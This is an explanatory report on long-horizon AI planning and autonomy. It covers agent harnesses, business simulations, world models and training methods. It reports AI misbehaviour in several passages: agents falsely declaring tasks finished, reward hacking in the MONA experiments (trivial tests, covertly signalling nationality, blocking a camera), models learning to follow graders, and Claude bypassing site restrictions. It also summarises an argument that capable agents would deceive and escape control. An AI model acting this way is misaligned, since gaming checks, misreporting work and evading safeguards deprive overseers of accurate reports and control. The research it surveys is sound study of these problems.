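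In December 2025 the project moved to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. One agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 and a second acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Adding a supervising agent was evidently not enough to prevent bad decisions.

Andon Labs has an agent called Mona managing a café with human staff in Stockholm. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales but lost money on one event it took on for exposure. Sales alone do not show whether the café makes a profit.

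The newest trial removed human help. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started five each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. One business, which printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. Few people could make a new company profitable in 77 hours, so the losses are weak evidence about planning. The ranking is more informative, because Astra came first by spending the least, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

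### Before trusting a score

A clean record over three runs is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that goes bankrupt in 30% of runs still has a 34% chance of surviving three in a row (0.7³). Small gaps between models can also be noise. Claude Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 by $245, while Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181 for their averages. A reported score may also be a best result rather than an average. GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million in CEO-Bench comes from the only one of its three runs that did not end in bankruptcy.

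The number of simulated worlds also matters, because a strategy that suits one market may fail in another, and more runs in the same world would not reveal this. CEO-Bench used a single random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, for all its runs, and AutoVend used a single seed for all its models' runs.

Scoring an agent only on its final cash can also reward short-term planning. In their best CEO-Bench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers even earlier. This barely hurt their scores, because the simulation ended on day 500 and only cash counted. A test for a project with no end date should hide the simulation's end date from the agent or score the condition of the business at the end.

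## Build a long-running system out of assistant models

Developers are building better harnesses to try to prevent the record-keeping mistakes seen in the business simulations, and some have kept language models working on one project for days or weeks. These systems are the nearest existing alternative to the single far-sighted machine in line 3 of the argument. They differ from one another mainly in how much they leave to a person.

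### Four ways to share the work

In the least autonomous arrangement, a person keeps the plan and asks an assistant for help with parts of it. A settlement council might ask for a crop rotation and a list of spare parts, then decide how the two fit together. This suits projects where a few important decisions depend on what the members want. It fails when there is more work than the person can direct, because the assistant stops after each answer. It can also fail because the person never asks about the thing that goes wrong.

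A model can instead draft the whole plan and wait for a person to approve each stage. This works best when someone can check each stage before the next one starts, and a program can do part of the checking, as in LLM-Modulo. But approval becomes a formality if the draft is too long or too technical for the person approving it. Early mistakes can also carry through into everything built on the plan, which is why an engineer at Anthropic who built a planning agent for software told it to leave out fine technical detail.

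A more autonomous agent keeps the plan in files and works alone between reviews. This suits work the agent can test on its own, such as rewriting an old program without changing its output. The agent may still stop early, repeat an approach that already failed, or pass a weak test without doing the job. OpenAI's agents could not finish most of the company's longer research tasks on their own, so a reviewer should expect to reject much of the unattended work.

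A team of agents can share the work on a project that splits into many separate pieces. When Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, they shared a graph of theorem statements and used it to decide which proofs to attempt next. Anthropic found that the graph let the agents work in parallel and made up for their unreliable memory. Teams do badly when the pieces depend closely on one another, because the agents duplicate or overwrite each other's work.

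### A run that lasted several days

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a run in which one agent did most of the work of writing a program that predicts the pattern of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Cosmologists already had such a program, CLASS, but Mishra-Sharma wanted a version that would make it much faster to fit theories to data. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had only a general knowledge of the field and could not have written the program alone in a reasonable time.

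The method works like this:

1. Before the run, the person and the model write a plan. Here it called for every feature of CLASS, with the main results agreeing to within 0.1%. The harness keeps the plan in the context window, and the agent can revise it.
2. The agent reads its progress file and picks the next task.
3. It writes the code for that task and tests the results against those of CLASS.
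4. It saves each working version, so that a later mistake cannot destroy earlier work.
5. It updates the progress file with its results, known faults, and the approaches that failed. Without a record of failures, later sessions try the same dead ends again.
6. When the context window is nearly full, the harness compacts it, which means replacing the long history with a summary.
7. If the session ends, a fresh one starts with no memory of it, reads the plan and the progress file, and goes back to step 2.
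8. When the agent reports that it has finished, a loop can ask whether it has really met the target and send it back to work.

The agent can also start sub-agents, which are further copies of the model, each with its own context window. A sub-agent might trace one error through the program and return only what it found, which keeps the details out of the main agent's window.

After a few days, the new program's results were within 1% of those from CLASS. The program was not accurate enough everywhere for professional use, but comparable programs had taken researchers months or years. For a while the agent tested only one set of input values, which hid many bugs. It also spent hours on errors that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. Mishra-Sharma followed the agent's progress by phone and could change its instructions at any time.

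The wording of the task list matters too. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes agents that tried to build a whole web application at once and ran out of context halfway through. Agents in later sessions then saw that some features worked and declared the job done. The fix was to have the agent in the first session list more than 200 features and mark every one as failing. Later agents could then see what remained, and they were instructed to make steady progress and leave the program in working condition.

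### What to keep in the context window

A model's recall gets worse as its context window fills. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, gives the example of an agent that has to compare eight research reviews totaling about 329,000 tokens. A harness can reduce the load by compacting the whole conversation into a summary, clearing old documents that the agent could open again, or letting the agent write notes to a file that outlasts the session.

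Clearing is the safest of these, because the agent can fetch the document again. Compaction can lose a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. Notes persist between sessions, but they help only if the agent writes down the right things and reads them.

An alternative to compaction is to start a fresh session with a written handover. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, even after compaction. Starting a fresh session stopped this, but the new session depended entirely on the handover. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly didn't wrap up early, so Anthropic removed the fresh starts. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the agent that wrote the code kept working for more than two hours.

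Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these go out of date as models improve. In a project meant to outlast many models, the harness should therefore be replaceable. The plan, notes and tests should be in plain files that a different system or a person could take over.

### Have something else check the work

Agents are poor judges of their own work. Anthropic found that they praised it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre, so the company added a separate agent to evaluate it. At first the evaluator was also too lenient. It would identify a real fault, then decide that the fault did not matter and approve the work. It became useful after an engineer spent several rounds comparing its verdicts with their own and rewriting its instructions.

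In one comparison, an agent working alone built a program for making video games. The program looked finished, but its games did not respond to the player's controls. A system with a planner, a builder and an evaluator produced games that people could play, though it cost more than 20 times as much. Unlike Miró López-Feliu and colleagues' ineffective critic, the evaluator could click through the running program and find what was broken.

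*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what each part of a harness contributes. The paper tested a system on 104 everyday jobs, such as researching a topic and turning it into a presentation. The harness splits a request into at most six subtasks and passes their results along in compact form. It then checks the finished product against the original request and repairs any faults. Another language model scored the results.

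| Version, all using the model GLM-5.2 | Score | Average time | Jobs with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting, no final check | 77.1% | 28 minutes | 52 |
| Splitting only | 80.4% | 38 minutes | 54 |
| Final check only | 80.4% | 30 minutes | 51 |
| Both | 82.1% | 54 minutes | 58 |

The final check raised the score as much as splitting did but added about two minutes instead of ten. The full version scored five points higher than the simplest but took nearly twice as long, and the simplest still did better on 12 of the jobs. With only 104 jobs, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Memory mattered more than either feature. Zheng and colleagues left it on in every version because without it the agent lost track of its progress or overflowed its context window and could not finish.

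The choice of model made a larger difference. With the same harness, scores ranged from 61% to 82% across five models. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen et al.) lists the relative contribution of model and harness as an open problem. These figures do not settle it, because even the simplest version of OneDayAgent had memory and tools, but they suggest that elaborate organisation will not make up for a weak model. The jobs took less than an hour on average, so the results are weak evidence about runs that last for weeks.

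### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in two weeks of early 2026. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing. Their compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

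Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, chose the goal and some of the design. No agent was in charge. Each one started with an empty context window, read the notes, claimed a task by writing a small file, finished it, merged its changes and stopped. Agents usually chose the task that seemed most obvious to do next. When an agent stopped, the harness started a new session.

This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. It broke down when the agents had to compile Linux, which was effectively one giant test. All 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so each agent could look for a different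 bug.

The agents picked their own tasks, but a person worked out how to divide the hardest part of the job. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents given a faulty test will solve the wrong problem.

The compiler still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who likened the compiler to "a competent textbook implementation". Building something that people have built many times, with a finished example to check against, is an easier test of planning than founding a settlement.

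### Hundreds of agents build a browser

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, had a larger team of agents build a web browser. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week without human intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code. In a separate project, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own product from one programming framework to another, though people still had to review the result carefully.

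Organising the team took several attempts. At first all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, which only one could change at a time. Twenty agents did the work of two or three because the rest were waiting. They also chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a difficult part of the browser.

Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the next attempts and the design that lasted. One version put a single agent in charge of planning, assigning work, reviewing it and merging it. That agent began to stop at random, do the work itself and announce that it had finished when it had not. The final design separates the roles:

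- A root planner is responsible for the whole goal. It writes tasks but no code.
- When part of the project is large enough, the planner gives it to a sub-planner, which can appoint sub-planners of its own.
- Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without contact with other workers. It then sends its planner a report of what it did, what it found and what worries remain.

At its peak this system saved about 1,000 changes an hour, a speed it reached by tolerating errors. When Lin's team required every change to be perfect, one small mistake could stop all work as many agents rushed to fix it. Letting mistakes stand for a while kept their number small and steady, but the code was rarely free of them. Tolerating errors this way would be reckless in software that controls a settlement's air supply, though it is acceptable in an experimental browser that nobody has to use.

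Although the system ran for a week without intervention, Lin's team rewrote the instructions between runs. An early version of the browser had a structure that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin traced to the original specification. The agents carried out poor instructions as faithfully as good ones. A system like this can therefore work in the wrong direction for a long time unless someone outside it notices.

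### A mathematician and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with Claude, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

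Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student and had tried to learn every tool that might help. In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. He says that after that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

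Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement, which relied on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. He replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

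Mathematicians could check the proof without reading those pages. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the day after the proof's release, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs, which accepted every step. A person still has to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can check only that the argument proves the theorem as stated. According to DonanımHaber's *Türk matematikçi Riemann hipotezini yapay zeka ile çözdü*, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative vouched for the result.

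When staff at Anthropic had earlier simply asked Claude to try the hypothesis, it did not find a proof, although it produced a new result on a related question. Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference, but the model may also have improved in the meantime. Nobody has reported running the same model with and without a mathematician's guidance.

| | C compiler | Browser | Riemann hypothesis |
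|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | Carlini | Lin | Alpöge |
| Who divided the work? | Agents chose tasks; Carlini found a way to split up the Linux problem | A root planner and its sub-planners | Alpöge chose the approach; Claude worked out later parts |
| What checked the result? | Standard tests and comparison with GCC | Mainly the agents' own runs and reports | Lean, with people confirming the theorem's statement |
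| How long did it take? | Two weeks | About a week | About six weeks |

All three are successes that companies chose to publish, so they show that such systems can succeed, but not how often they do. Confidence in each result depends more on how strictly it was checked than on how many agents worked on it. The proof passed the strictest check, while the browser, which was checked least strictly, usually had small faults.

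### Tools, agents and services

People were arguing about these designs long before anyone could build them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Such a tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows its answer to a person, who decides whether to act. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought even an extremely capable system could work this way and would be safer than one that acted on its own conclusions.

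The Riemann proof comes closest to this idea. Claude did a great deal of unsupervised work on it, but Alpöge received an argument that he could publish or throw away. A tool in Karnofsky's sense could not have built the browser nearly as fast, because a person approving each of the 1,000 changes an hour would have had 3.6 seconds to read it.

Speed is a lesser problem for Karnofsky than comprehension. A person who cannot understand the advice has no real basis for accepting or refusing it, so the machine effectively makes the decision. Lean solves this problem for proofs by checking them, but no program can check whether a plan for a Martian town is wise.

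In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen replied to the case for tools with two reasons to expect people to turn them into agents. First, a person in the loop is slow and expensive, so a business that removes the person will outcompete one that does not. Second, a system that can choose what to read, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more and perform better than one that only answers questions.

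Much of this prediction has come true. Lin began by telling a model to "keep going" by hand, then built software to do it. Mishra-Sharma writes that leaving agents idle overnight now feels like a waste. People also hand over bigger decisions than before. Anthropic's earlier harness needed a detailed specification from the user, while the later one turned a single sentence about a video game program into a list of 16 features.

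But even if agents usually win, a project may not need one. Gwern's argument is about competition, and it is strongest where mistakes are easy to undo. If Carlini's agents broke the compiler, they could restore yesterday's version. A crew deciding whether to open a valve has no such option and may gladly accept a slower system that waits for approval. People also chose the goals in all three cases, so the agents were autonomous only in how they pursued them. Lin's agents did not question their goal even when the instructions were bad.

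Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a third design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a large collection of AI services could do anything a single general agent could. Each service would have a limited task, budget and time, and some would specialise in planning or in building new services. No part of the collection would need a lasting goal of its own.

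The compiler fits this description well. Nearly 2,000 short sessions produced it, with no memory carried between them and no agent responsible for the whole. This is direct evidence that a large project does not need a single continuous AI, at least when good tests keep the parts working together.

The browser is harder for Drexler to explain. Agents with equal status avoided the difficult work until Lin's team made one planner responsible for the entire goal. Dividing a system into services does not by itself limit the goals it pursues. If a planner directs hundreds of workers towards one goal, the whole system may behave like the unified agent that Drexler hoped to avoid, even though each worker is limited.

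Even so, the root planner does not have to be a machine. In Lin's design it writes no code, but assigns tasks and reads reports, much as the Environment Agency does for the Thames defences. A human planner could not keep up with hundreds of workers building a browser for a week. But if a project's largest decisions were years apart, a council would have time to do the planner's job itself, with agents working below it.

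## Train a model to plan for distant outcomes

In the compiler and browser projects, the model chose the next action, but much of the foresight came from people, test programs and task lists. Yann LeCun thinks no amount of such software will turn a language model into a good planner. He argues that language models' errors compound, and that a machine has to learn how the world responds to actions so that it can predict a plan's results before carrying it out. Other researchers keep the language model and train it on the results of longer and longer tasks. If either approach worked over decades, it would produce the far-sighted machine that line 3 of the argument requires.

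### LeCun's design for a planning machine

LeCun (2022) set out his design in a position paper, as a direction for research. It has six modules, which Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes. In a machine that ran a greenhouse on Mars, they would do the following:

- **Perception** estimates the present state of the greenhouse from its sensors.
- The **world model** predicts the state that will follow from an action, such as the temperature at dawn if the heater stays off.
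- The **cost** module gives each predicted state a number, and lower is better. Slides from Temple University divide it into an intrinsic cost, which the designers fix, and a critic, which learns. The intrinsic cost might penalise dead plants. The critic estimates costs that will arise later.
- **Short-term memory** stores present and predicted states along with their costs.
- The **actor** looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.
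- The **configurator** sets up the other five for the task at hand.

To plan, the machine searches over predicted outcomes:

1. Perception estimates the present state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after each one.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 to 5 repeat. The modules are differentiable, which means that the machine can calculate how a small change to an action would change the cost, so it need not adjust at random.
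6. The machine carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

This is receding-horizon control with a learned model, so the model's errors still limit how far ahead the system can usefully plan. LeCun proposes to address this by predicting less detail. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract description of the next scene instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the flutter of each leaf.

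The hierarchical version, H-JEPA, stacks several of these predictors. The lowest predicts the next few moments in detail, and each higher one predicts further ahead in less detail. A high level might plan to double the wheat harvest in five years. The steps of that plan become targets for the level below, and so on down to the lowest level, which controls the valves.

In principle, a hierarchy can plan far ahead with only a few steps at each level. If the lowest level plans ten steps of one second, and each step of a higher level covers ten steps of the level below, ten levels reach 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years. But each step at the top lasts about 32 years, so a century of records contains only three. A machine could learn the lower levels from experience but would have almost no examples for learning the top ones.

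### How far ahead learned world models have looked

Meta tested part of the design on robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned from over a million hours of video and images, mostly from the internet, without any information about actions. Researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. In two laboratories, they gave the system a picture of the desired result, and it searched for movements whose predicted outcome matched the picture. The arm picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the system needed no reward or training for those tasks.

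The transfer from video to robotics is impressive, but the plans were very short. For picking and placing, people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, so the model never had to plan more than a few seconds ahead.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learned a much longer task: finding diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. This requires gathering wood, making tools, mining iron and making better tools before digging for the diamond. DreamerV3 learned a world model from its own play, then trained its actor and critic on sequences generated by that model.

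A game could last 30 minutes, at 20 steps a second. DreamerV3 simulated only 15 steps at a time, or three-quarters of a second. Its critic estimated the rewards beyond that point, with an effective horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds. The agent also received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, so it always had a fairly near goal.

| System | How far it imagined | Length of the job | What covered the rest |
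|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | A few seconds at most | Moving one object | Pictures of intermediate stages |
| DreamerV3 | 0.75 seconds | Up to 30 minutes | A learned critic and 12 rewarded milestones |

In both cases, people did some of the long-range planning by choosing the intermediate goals.

LeCun left Meta and launched AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models, in January 2026. The company's statement, which Conffab reproduces, lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among the intended uses. Sacra's *AMI's Research-First Slows Data* reports that in March the company was still training its models and proving them with partners. Its planned system would adapt a model to one site, simulate possible actions and choose a safe one. Such a system could be very useful to people running an air plant on Mars, but planning a settlement's next century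 would require far more.

### Why late rewards are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning can in principle teach a model to choose actions for their distant results, if training scores it only on the final outcome. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier actions contributed to that outcome.

Suppose a project involves n independent decisions, each of which raises or lowers the final score by one point. A trainer who sees only that score must separate the effect of any one decision from the noise of the others. Detecting that effect at two standard errors takes about 4(n−1) complete trials, which is about 400 trials for 100 decisions and 40,000 for 10,000. A computer can play 40,000 games, but nobody can rerun the first century of a settlement to get more trials.

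The same problem arises in training language models. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If the method scores only the final result, it reinforces every step of a good attempt equally, including any mistakes that didn't affect the result.

A critic helps by estimating the total future reward from each state. After every step, training moves the estimate towards what the next state suggests:

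new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × next state's estimate − old estimate)

Here α sets how far the estimate moves with each update. If a greenhouse design makes a good harvest less likely, the estimate drops immediately, and the method attributes the drop to the latest action without waiting for the harvest. But the critic must first be trained on enough harvests to learn which states lead to good ones, and a hundred-year plan for Mars has no past outcomes to train on.

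The trainer can also reward milestones, as in Minecraft, but the milestones may be badly chosen. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. An agent that earns a reward for each new greenhouse may keep building them after the settlement has enough food.

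The remaining option is to train the agent in simulation, where it can run through thousands of simulated centuries in a week and give the critic plenty of outcomes to learn from. But the agent will become good at planning for the simulated Mars, including whatever the programmers got wrong about the real one.

### Let an overseer supply the foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that does not wait for distant results at all. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises its expected total of

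rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward for the present step and γ is the discount factor. MONA trains it to maximise only

rₜ + aₜ

where aₜ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This sets γ to zero, so the agent gains nothing from preparing a later reward. It can still learn actions that pay off much later, provided that the overseer sees why they are a good idea.

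The purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a trick that increases reward later. The overseer's approval of an action must therefore not depend on what happened next. If it did, the overseer would reward tricks it didn't understand because they worked.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

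In the first, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they weren't thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were so simple that a bad program could pass them. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

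In the second, the agent summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without the forbidden information, and the swap did not affect its performance.

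The third was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, and the camera would then end the episode. An agent trained over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one block and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in just one block.

The researchers also used the grid to test less accurate foresight by adding random errors to the overseer's approval. With more errors, the agent needed a longer training horizon to do the job well, and longer horizons made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, training with some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating.

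Consistent errors are harder to handle than random ones, because an overseer who consistently fails to see the value of a strategy will never approve it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder until later play in the match showed that it was brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty teaching that move. MONA also cannot prevent cheating that takes a single step. The researchers do not recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

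They suggest giving the overseer more help, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. The help has to be with forecasting, however. When they let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and based the approval on the result, the agent went back to encoding nationality.

MONA's great advantage for a century-long project is that the agent can be trained on feedback available now, such as a council's judgement this year of a proposed water system. But the trained agent will plan only as far ahead as the council can follow. The two language-model experiments lasted two steps each, so they provide little evidence of how well this works over a long project. They do show that an agent can learn to take useful preparatory steps without any training to pursue the final result, which is evidence against the idea in line 3 that the machine itself must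 have the distant goal.

### The case against building long-term planners

Some researchers think that developers should not build the machine in line 3 even if they can. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a *Science* article whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, make roughly this argument:

1. An agent that maximises reward over a long period does better if nobody can interrupt it or change its reward.
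2. A sufficiently capable agent would therefore have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. The same holds for other agents that plan over long periods, because almost any distant goal is easier to reach without interference.
3. Testing is unlikely to reveal this. A capable agent that recognises a test has every reason to behave well until the test is over, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape would be dangerous in itself.
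4. So governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Unusually for debates about AI risk, the argument depends on how far into the future the agent's goals extend. An agent whose goals cover only the next ten minutes has little use for power next year.

One objection is that training with reward does not necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward. Training strengthens whatever led to high scores, which may be a habit or an interest in the task itself. This objection weakens the first step for agents trained with reinforcement learning, though an agent with a lasting interest in the task might still resist interruption.

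A different objection is that the rule should regulate agents by how far they act on their own, as *Position* (2025) proposes, instead of by the computing power behind them. It would then treat a model that writes a hundred-year plan for a council differently from one that carries the plan out. Cohen and colleagues could reply that a persuasive plan from a deceptive model is dangerous too, especially if nobody on the council can check it.

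The third step is the one that experiments can address most directly, by looking for motives that ordinary tests would miss.

### What models learned about their graders in 2026

A model that pursues good work and one that pursues a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI, trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other set swapped the two styles. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

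The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader more, while their preferences among other authorities changed much less. On a test where finishing the task meant breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, they measured an open model before and after training that taught it to cheat, and its average tendency to follow the grader rose from 33 points to 86.

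The effect did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it casts little doubt on the o3 result, but it suggests that the details of training matter.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a way to find out which details those are. Their mathematical framework, presented in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. If that is right, the broad training that makes an agent general also makes reward-seeking more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that a trait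 can spread merely because it tends to accompany high-scoring behaviour, but cannot spread if it never appears in the model's attempts. Removing an unwanted trait early may therefore be easier than training it away later.

These results support the worry that a model can learn to seek a high score from its grader, but they are much weaker evidence of long-range scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that a classic reward-seeker wants a high score in the current episode, which is a short-term aim. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment that deliberately trained a model on badly designed tasks. The model cheated on graded work but behaved normally elsewhere, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

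Anthropic's October 2026 report on its own models covers actual use as well as tests. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* says that Anthropic described most of these as persistence, meaning the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company judged the effects minimal. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it is removing or fixing training tasks that rewarded such workarounds.

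None of this required planning beyond the task at hand. It is still a warning for long projects, because buyers want agents that persist through years of setbacks. Training that rewards only the final result rewards an agent for getting past a safety rule just as it does for getting past a broken pump, unless someone notices the violation and penalises it.

### What learned foresight could add

A trained planner could do two things that are hard to get from a harness around an assistant. It could find good strategies that no person would have suggested, as AlphaGo did. It could also learn from sensor data how a particular environment behaves. This matters on Mars, because the text a language model was trained on will be a poor guide to the local soil.

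This approach has not yet been shown to have an advantage over long periods. DreamerV3 needed milestones chosen by people in games that lasted half an hour, while teams of language-model agents have worked for weeks from written plans. The two approaches also increasingly overlap, since those language models gained some of their skill through reinforcement learning. Convincing evidence would be an agent giving up something early for a benefit months later, with no reward in between, in a world that differs from its training simulator.

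Until then, it makes sense to use a learned world model where its forecasts can often be checked against results and corrected. It could run the greenhouse's heating, where a bad forecast shows up by morning. It could also be one of several sources of advice on where to build a settlement, but its forecasts for the fiftieth year would depend on a simulator that nobody had been able to check.

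## Decide how much autonomy a space settlement needs

Some writers see settling space as the main reason to want autonomous general AI. They argue that a machine building a habitat light years from the nearest engineer cannot wait for instructions, and that no one can predict what it will find.

### The case for sending a general machine

Part of the case for sending machines instead of people is weight. In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, Hein (2016) estimates that taking people to another star would require roughly 100 tonnes of spacecraft per person, because they need a habitat and life support for the whole journey. A machine would mainly need computers, which Hein assumes must be powerful enough to simulate a human brain, at about 10²⁰ operations a second. Extrapolating from existing hardware, he estimates that such a computer would weigh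 about 40 tonnes in 2050. Solar panels and radiators would add about 100 tonnes each, and other parts would bring the total to about 260 tonnes. If computers keep improving, the machine should become lighter than one passenger's share of the ship some time this century.

That is a reason to send a machine, but not necessarily one with general intelligence. Hein says that exploring a star system or building with local materials might be "AI-complete", meaning that it requires human-level intelligence, in which case the mission would need AGI. He also notes that people once thought image recognition was AI-complete, until narrow programs learned to do it better than humans.

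In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) argue that a space colony is so complex that unexpected things will happen in it, and that dealing with them takes improvisation and creativity. They conclude that building a colony requires a broad range of abilities at or above the human level. But they think most uses of AI in interstellar travel don't need AGI, because narrow systems could in principle do the specific tasks involved.

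*Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, hopes AI will lead to new materials and energy sources, and eventually let humanity "travel the stars". This is a claim about what AI could help people invent. Researchers on Earth could use an AI assistant to design a fusion engine, and a ship with that engine might carry no general AI.

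The case for autonomous general AI in space combines four reasons that support different conclusions:

- **Signal delay** means that someone or something on the spot must be able to act without Earth's approval.
- **Danger to people** is a reason to use robots, but a person in a nearby shelter can steer a robot.
- **Unfamiliar conditions** call for generality, which people can supply if they are there.
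- **Sheer duration** calls for spare parts, good records and a way of holding to the goal, which lasting institutions might provide.

None of these reasons alone requires a machine that is both autonomous and general. A settlement needs one when a problem is unfamiliar and urgent, and no capable person is close enough to help.

### Which decisions can wait for Earth

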